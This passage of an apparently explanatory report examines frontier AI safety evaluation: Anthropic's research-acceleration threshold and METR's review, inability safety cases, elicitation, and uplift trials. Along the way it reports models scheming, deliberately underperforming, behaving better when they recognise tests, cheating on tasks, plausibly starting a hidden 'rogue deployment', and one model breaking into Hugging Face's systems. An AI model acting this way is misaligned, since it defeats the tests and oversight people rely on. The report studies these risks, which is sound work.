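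Even a firm estimate that the pace had doubled would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The policy compares the current pace with what the company would expect without significant help from AI, while METR compares it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old one. The current pace would then be only about 1.6 times the pace without AI. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI. On this literal reading of the policy, METR's central estimates put Anthropic below the threshold in October. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report and the policy that the company seemed to have crossed it already.

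Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement, because they lack much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR kept control of its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement more than METR considers ideal.

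### The November determination

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law required it to tell investors about its risks in a filing. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

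On 10 November, Anthropic reported in the third version, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some forecasts for future models, but these were redacted.

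The newest model at the time was Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had released it the day before, along with Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The model also did not seem close to being able to replace all the company's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) discussed this assessment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

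Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because the system card assesses one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. The policy counts an acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Waiting to observe one would take too long, since the research behind a faster trend is finished by the time the trend shows up in test scores. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. By its own determination, Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 10 November, but whether it had already done so in July remains disputed.

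### Whether the risk was high

Crossing the threshold is weak evidence about the risk at that moment. For faster research to cause a catastrophe, it would have to produce dangerous abilities, and safeguards would have to fail or arrive too late. The threshold measures only whether research has sped up. METR could therefore think that the July models had plausibly crossed it and still agree that they posed little risk.

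If those models had crossed the threshold, it would have been a false alarm, but an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so low risk in July does not imply low risk a year later.

METR's verdict on the August report also covers only the July models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September again rated the risk from automated research as low. It placed the model well below the company's human researchers and described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with existing trends. In its November filing, however, Anthropic warned that as AI does more of the work, the company might lose sight of processes that then become hard for any person or group to understand and control.

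### What the crossing changed

Crossing a threshold could once oblige Anthropic to pause, but the 2026 policy attaches much weaker consequences to the threshold for AI research.

Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its plans include "moonshot" projects for unusually strong security, but it had already launched these by April, seven months before it determined that it had met the threshold. It could also work on the other plans without having met the threshold.

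The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are far stricter, though Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. Under them, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that its models will not significantly increase the chance of a catastrophe caused by users backed by leading states, including users who steal the models. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive.

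Anthropic has promised to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match their level of protection. Neither promise is likely to apply when several companies are close together and reveal little about their safeguards.

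Crossing the threshold can also trigger the mandatory outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. But if only future models justify the determination, a current model does not necessarily trigger this rule. On 10 November, Anthropic removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but it did not designate one. This left it unclear whether the rule applied to any current model, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination.

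### Whether to keep a threshold or revise it

One view is that a threshold should bind a company even if crossing it looks harmless. The company sets it in advance so that the decision isn't left to people who will later have strong commercial reasons to continue. If they can dismiss each crossing because the current model seems safe, the threshold adds little to their ordinary judgement. This argument is especially strong for automated research, where the evidence arrives late and Anthropic has admitted that it missed an earlier acceleration. By the time the danger is obvious, AI may be doing much of the research needed to assess it.

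The opposing view is that a threshold only stands in for the danger, so people should revise it when they find that it tracks the danger badly. A strict response to the wrong condition could stop useful work, including safety research, without reducing the risk. In 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to spread and sustain itself without human help, with a checkpoint that only prompts further testing and preparation. It did so after concluding that the original level of ability did not call for stricter safeguards. The April revision of the research threshold is also easy to defend, because doubling productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

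The July revision is harder to judge. Its rationale does not depend on how close Anthropic was to the threshold, since a steady pace is a weaker sign of runaway progress than a rising one. But Anthropic would face the consequences of crossing the threshold, and it ruled out one way of crossing a week before the date for which it would have to report whether it had crossed. A revision would be more credible if outsiders approved it, or if the old definition stayed in force until they had reviewed the new one. Even a perfect definition would have constrained Anthropic only slightly, because the policy required little of the company once it crossed the threshold.

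## Arguing from tests that a model is unable to cause harm

A developer that places a model below a capability threshold needs to argue from test results that the model cannot do serious damage. Engineers in industries such as nuclear energy, aviation and railways write such arguments as safety cases, which explain step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Clymer and colleagues describe how a safety case for AI could work. The developer lists everything it wants to deploy, including the staff and ordinary software around the models. It then replaces the vague claim "this won't cause a catastrophe" with specific ones, such as "the model's parameters won't leave the server". The developer has to show only that the probability of a catastrophe stays below some limit, for example 0.1%, for a limited period, and must then renew the case. Clymer and colleagues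 also want reviewers to read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous.

In an inability argument, the simplest kind of safety case, developers argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The argument doesn't depend on the model's goals, so it works even for a badly misaligned model. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability arguments at first and to need other kinds of argument as models become more capable.

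### The premises of an inability argument

In full, the argument has six premises:

1. A red team has found the ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team is good enough at finding such routes, compared with real attackers and the model.
3. A model that fails the proxy tasks could not be used to follow any of these routes.
4. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of the tasks.
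5. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
6. The model stays incapable throughout the period of use, even as it learns or people modify it.

In this kind of check, the system passes when the model fails the tasks.

To see how the premises fit together, let H be "the model can cause a catastrophe". Let R₁ to Rₙ be the claims that it can do so by each of the n known routes, and T₁ to Tₙ the claims that it can do the proxy tasks for each route. The argument is then:

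- If H, then R₁ or R₂ or … or Rₙ.
- If R₁, then T₁, and likewise for every other route.
- None of T₁ to Tₙ is true.
- Therefore H is false.

Each "if" statement says that if a model can cause a harm, it must have a certain ability. The conclusion uses the contrapositive, which is logically equivalent: if the model lacks that ability, it can't cause the harm. Similarly, if burglars can enter a house only through an unlocked door, locking every door keeps them out. But if there is an open window that nobody thought of, locking the doors doesn't show that burglars can't get in.

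A single missed route to harm breaks the argument, however badly the model does on the tasks for the known routes, and those tasks can't reveal the missed route. If there are 20 routes and a red team has an independent 95% chance of finding each, it has only a 36% chance of finding them all.

Users may later build better software around the model. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers either argue that this software will improve too little to make the model dangerous, or track the improvements and reassess the model when necessary.

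Proxy tasks are usually easier than causing the harm itself, so a model that can't cause the harm may still succeed at them and raise a false alarm. Making the tasks easier strengthens the third premise, because failure at an easier task is stronger evidence that the model can't cause the harm. But as models improve, they will succeed at easier tasks sooner, and the argument stops working once they do.

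### A cyber argument from top to bottom

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Each step either splits a claim into parts (decomposition) or replaces it with a similar claim that is easier to establish (substitution). Each step also needs a side claim, for example that the parts cover the whole claim or that the substitute represents the original well. The table follows one path from the top claim to a single test result.

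| Claim | What the step to the next claim assumes |
|---|---|
| Deploying the model poses no unacceptable risk | The developer has identified every major area of risk, and the combined risk is acceptable |
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Monitoring and a quick response after release will deal with new kinds of attack |
| The model poses no unacceptable risk of conventional attacks | The developer has found the scenarios that demand the least ability |
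| The model does not help a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could | The chosen exercises represent the real work |
| The model does not raise a non-expert to apprentice level in exercises on finding flaws | The test setups cover the ways in which an attacker would use the model, and the testers followed best practice |
| In one setup, the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline | None, because this is a measurement |

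The exercises are "capture the flag" tasks, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate tasks. Testers can run each task fully automatically, with a person supervising the model, or as a trial that measures how much the model helps people. A developer with three scenarios, two tasks per scenario and three setups per task would need 18 results like the one in the last row, and a single score above the baseline would invalidate the argument.

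Only the last row is a measurement. The others depend on expert judgement, and some are easy to get wrong. For example, the risks from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control could each be just below a limit of 0.1% but together come to almost 0.3%.

The developer tests the least demanding scenarios because a model that cannot help with those should not be able to help with harder ones. This assumes that the same tasks are hard for models and people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI abilities are uneven compared with human ones. A model might fail at a task that a beginner finds easy and still help with one that normally takes an expert, so a scenario that is easy for people working alone may not be the easiest for a person using the model.

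The tests also leave out kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet, since developers can't write proxy tasks for them. Under the template, the developer watches for such attacks after release and revises the case if they appear. This works better for a model on the developer's own servers than for one that people can download, because the developer cannot withdraw every downloaded copy.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some claims in the template could be false. They think writing out the argument is still useful, because people who disagree about a model's safety can find the specific claim they disagree about.

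### Abilities that every route would need

A developer can avoid listing every route to a harm if it can find an ability that all of them require. Google DeepMind tried this in a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case covered severe harm from scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and how people use and oversee it. If so, a model that lacks either one cannot cause the harm by any route. The company concluded from proxy tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

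This approach depends on the two abilities being necessary, rather than on the list of routes being complete. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they are. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months.

In two incidents, a single change caused enormous damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

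Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to make a harmful change look innocent. But they show that ordinary checks sometimes let a disastrous change through, so the model might need much less stealth than the most skilled humans have.

The reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness. The safety case did not define severe harm, and it was unclear whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory.

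Some of the same people returned to the safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They imagined a robot manufacturer that wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 and tries to reuse Google DeepMind's argument. They list eleven unresolved objections to it:

| Objection | Severity |
|---|---|
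| Harm could occur without stealth | Moderate |
| "Basic situational awareness" is too vague to test | Moderate |
| The model may use strategies unlike any human's, so comparing it with humans may understate the risk | Structural |
| The model may get past oversight without human-like stealth, and has more opportunities than an employee | Moderate |
| An agent could try many options by brute force without understanding its situation | Moderate |
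| The stealth tests are unrealistic and also measure other abilities | Moderate |
| The awareness tests are narrow and have no safeguard against deliberate underperformance | Moderate |
| A model that recognises a test could change its behaviour | High |
| The evidence on both abilities comes from the same kind of test | High |
| The human baselines are noisy, and on two of five tasks the comparison with the model reverses | Moderate |
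| Tools, memory and accumulated context could add stealth that the tested model lacked | High |

The first five objections are about whether the two abilities are necessary or well defined. The other six, including all three rated "high", are about whether the tests show that the model lacks those abilities. An unresolved objection shows where the argument needs more evidence, but does not prove that the conclusion is false.

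Google DeepMind's argument is not strictly an inability argument, because it relies partly on oversight inside the company. This also creates a problem for the manufacturer, because a customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight.

### How much ability the tests bring out

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not find the right way to use the model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers get and the score a determined user could get.

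A model's test score can depend heavily on the tools it is given. In 2024, researchers at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on a collection of real software problems. It solved 1.3% of them when it received relevant files and wrote a correction in one go, and 12.5% when it used SWE-agent, a program that let it search through files, edit them and run code. If a developer had set the limit at 5%, the model would have passed the check in the simple setup and failed it with the tools.

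Prompts can matter just as much. In 2022, Google researchers gave PaLM school mathematics problems with a few solved examples. When the examples also showed the reasoning behind the answers, its score rose from 18% to 57%. Reasoning models now work through problems this way without being asked, so testers are unlikely to overlook this improvement. But nobody had measured it when PaLM was trained, and later discoveries could have similar effects on current models.

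METR tries to narrow the gap before each measurement. Its testers first use a small set of development tasks to choose the software that connects the model to its tools and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, and check whether it cheated or ran out of tokens. The process takes at least one or two weeks. This is thorough for a test of many tasks, but an attacker can spend months on the one task they need the model to do.

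Fine-tuning is the strongest way to test whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it. Usually, people demonstrate the tasks and the model learns to imitate them. If the model still fails, Clymer and colleagues consider this strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least for the methods demonstrated. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, is weaker evidence, because a model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from.

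In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can recover hidden abilities. They trained language models to hide certain abilities, so they knew what the models could do. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore an ability completely. Training on one hidden ability sometimes restored others too. Reinforcement learning often worked without demonstrations, but it was less reliable.

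These results support the fifth premise for tasks that people can demonstrate well, but less so for tasks where the model may outperform its trainers or where each demonstration takes an expert several days. The researchers hid the abilities themselves through ordinary training, and an ability that a model hides for other reasons may be harder to recover.

### Models that recognise tests

Testers also need the model to try as hard in a test as it would in real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them records of conversations and tasks from both. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

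Models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model did so in about 13% of the conversations in an automated safety test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks at an extremely low rate. The two results do not conflict, because they come from different models and tasks. The 2026 paper describes its figures as a lower bound, because its search can miss remarks and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

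Researchers can instead look inside the model for awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It tested whether a simple calculation on a model's internal numbers can reveal that the model is being tested, whether the model writes that it is, and whether altering those numbers changes its behaviour. These measures can disagree, so a model that never mentions a test may still represent it internally.

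In one family of models, the researchers compared versions from different stages of training. Awareness was already present after the model had learned only to predict text, grew while the model learned from example answers, and then stayed about the same. But the effect on behaviour of altering the model's internal numbers grew with every stage. A developer who measured only awareness would have missed this change.

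Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, the model behaved worse in some tests. The model had therefore behaved well without the suppression partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

Experiments like this one measure what a model tends to do, but an inability argument depends on what it can do. Recognising a test does not by itself lower a model's score, though a model that recognises one can deliberately underperform. This possibility weakens an inability argument most when the testers have relied on prompting alone, and less when the model still fails after fine-tuning on good demonstrations.

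Test designers can also make tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides software that measures how easily models recognise a given test and how well each model recognises tests in general. Its collection includes tests from recent system cards. Developers could use these measurements to decide which tests to revise, though a test that today's models do not recognise may be obvious to later ones.

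### Tests that have become too easy

The fourth premise requires the model to fail. Once new models succeed at nearly all of a test's tasks, the test is saturated and can no longer support an inability argument.

METR's measurements show how quickly this can happen. METR estimates how long skilled people need to complete each of a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success at a task from the time people need. The model's 50% time horizon is the time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

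A model can succeed on tasks longer than its 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve of predicted success against task length is symmetric around this point if each doubling of length counts as an equal step. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 50% of 12-hour tasks. Its predicted success rate is then 20% on 48-hour tasks and about 6% on 192-hour tasks. An argument that the model is unable to cause harm must therefore use the length at which success becomes negligible, which is far beyond the 50% horizon.

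In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made its estimates more precise, but not for long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time.

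Soon afterwards, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports an estimate of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Even if a model fails every long task, a handful of them cannot establish inability. Using the reasoning behind the rule of three, suppose a model fails all five of the longest tasks, and that these are a random sample of similar tasks. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at the 95% confidence level is

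1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45.

So the model might still succeed at up to 45% of such tasks. With 31 failures in 31 tasks, the upper bound is 9%. But even at a 9% success rate, someone who tried 20 different tasks would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

Running each task several times helps less than adding tasks, because runs of the same task tend to have the same result. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

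New tasks take a lot of work to add, because someone has to measure how long people need to complete them. If three experts attempted each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours, they would need 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Cotra notes that METR already has to rely more on guesses of human completion times for long tasks.

The problem extends beyond METR's collection. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well OpenAI's model solves problems without first writing out its reasoning. Astra nearly saturated the tests, so the estimate of its time horizon is rough, between eight minutes and an hour. The researchers' median forecast, based on models up to April 2026, had been that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028.

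Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. They based this on METR's tests of public models. Developers need good measurements of these abilities to argue that a model cannot speed up AI research.

### Whether the model stays incapable

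The sixth premise is a forecast, and recent forecasts have been too low. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra had concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

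These figures compare different models, so they don't show that any single model became more capable after release. But developers often use one model's test results to judge the next few versions. In November 2025, METR concluded that further development along the lines of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose a low risk for the threats it had examined. It based this on a deliberately aggressive extrapolation of the time horizon over the next six months, and warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computation could break the trend.

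The reviewers also point out that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make a product more useful. Google DeepMind is therefore working to add abilities that its safety case requires a model to lack. The reviewers want such a case to state which observations would invalidate it. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and withdraw their approval if it does not.

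### Evidence beyond the scores

Evaluators have responded to these problems by combining test scores with other evidence. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote while working. This review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating.

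OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered how capable it expected the model to be, what the training had encouraged, how to bring out the model's abilities, and what tools and access the model would have. A developer knows these things better than any outsider. If OpenAI has never seen the model do better than METR's scores suggest, for example, a large elicitation gap is less likely.

Combining several lines of evidence adds less if they could all be wrong for the same reason. The checklist depends on the company's honesty and its understanding of the model, and the written reasoning may leave out something important. But a mistake in the checklist would not normally cause a misleading test score, so agreement between the checklist and the test is stronger evidence than agreement between two tests of the same kind. Google DeepMind's reviewers were concerned that the company's evidence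 on stealth and its evidence on situational awareness could share a flaw, because they came from similar tests.

Outside evaluators have also gained better access. According to METR's *Progress Report March–June 2026*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how company staff used the models. With this access, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without anyone's knowledge. METR therefore could not claim that the agents were unable to cause this kind of harm.

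Being allowed to test a model does not give evaluators the power to stop its release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) welcomes companies letting government institutes and others test models before release, but objects that such tests achieve little if the evaluators cannot verify that a model is safe and the company has no obligation to listen to them.

Barrett and colleagues think inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable models. They point to the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's model showed when it broke into Hugging Face's systems. The arguments can still work for weaker models, and for harms that require abilities well beyond those of current models. METR has been exploring tests of whether models would take catastrophic actions, rather than whether they could. Evaluation awareness is a more direct problem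 for these tests than for tests of ability, because a model that recognises a test may behave well in it but not in real use.

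## Trials that compare test scores with real effects

A developer whose model does well on tests of dangerous abilities can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause harm. But a high score doesn't show that people can use the model to cause harm. A model may answer questions about viruses better than virologists and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. The most direct way to find out how much a model helps is a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare what they achieve.

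### Beginners in a biology laboratory

According to METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, the research organisation Active Site tested whether models of this generation helped beginners with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

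The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The main measure of success was completing three tasks that resemble the central steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

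Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The group with models did somewhat better on parts of the work. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. So few people had finished the tasks that Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, estimating that models made success at a typical one 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

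The trial was too small for success rates this low. The researchers had planned for 19% of participants to succeed without models and 40% with them. At the observed rate of 6.6%, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12%. Risk thresholds can depend on far smaller effects. In the earlier example with 20 attackers a year and strong safeguards, the limit was 0.5 percentage points. A trial would need about 44,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise of that size, from 6.6% to 7.1%.

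### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners needed to see techniques demonstrated. But the trial gives reason to doubt that basic manual skills are a strong barrier. Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, and more than half the participants managed it without AI or a teacher.

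*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different skills. People can learn to pipette in days or weeks, whereas diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. In the paper's view, the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. The trial supports the claim that people learn individual techniques quickly, but about 94% of participants failed to complete the whole sequence in eight weeks.

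Bad advice explains part of the failure. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the group with models as requesting the right pieces, but only 12 in that group produced the right DNA, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the manual work.

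But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who requested any materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. That is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. The 41% may be too high for the whole group, because people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. This is evidence about the models' advice, and beginners might still fail to carry it out.

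The models gave bad advice even though they outscored most virologists on the benchmark. Hong and colleagues point out that experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. However, those who used models more did no better in cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

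*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also tested beginners with models from about the same period, but only on biology problems solved at a computer. Ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without models, and the other 47 each worked in one condition. Participants were 4.16 times more accurate with models than without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With models, they also beat experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

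Models working alone often beat the beginners who used them, so the beginners were not using the models' full ability, but they still gained a great deal. Poor prompting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole laboratory result, although some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience in testing models. Physical work and a long chain of steps probably mattered too, since one bad choice in the laboratory can waste days.

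### Software developers with and without AI

Trials with software developers bear on a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage the consequences. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on projects they knew well. They randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

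The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The best models of the time could solve about half the problems in a popular coding benchmark on their own, so neither the benchmark scores nor the developers' impressions showed the slowdown.

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

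| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates are compatible with no effect, but the true speed-up was probably larger than estimated, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has 30 tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for ten of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 10 of 60 hours, or 17%. If the developer holds back those ten tasks, the trial finds no saving.

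METR considers its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of about 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers, using values chosen to favour a large effect. Better models are another likely reason for the change. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the original trial found it plausible that AI had hindered developers at the time, but much harder to believe that the models available a few months later would.

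### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An automated grader runs tests on the model's proposed code change, or patch. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts, to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness.

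Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when the automated grader did. The grader rarely rejected acceptable code. Maintainers also reviewed AI patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found an acceptable patch for only one of those problems. The grader is therefore close to complete as a check for acceptable code, but far from sound.

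METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas people usually revise their work after a review, and many rejections concerned style or project standards. For dangerous abilities, the relevant rejections are those for code that did not solve the problem or broke something else, because an untidy program for breaking into a computer works just as well as a tidy one.

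The newest model in the study came out in September 2025. Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 93.9% on the benchmark, leaving almost no room to measure further progress. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, considers the benchmark a reliable proxy for AI's impact on software engineering, but METR's results suggest that it overstated how much of the 2025 models' work people could use without changes.

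### Research questions without an answer key

In most tests of AI research, an agent tries to improve a score on a fixed measure, and agents have beaten human experts at some of these tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions that no program can grade. The team gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model no longer resemble its training data.

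Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People intervened to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline, and ask for clearer writing. In a survey beforehand, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

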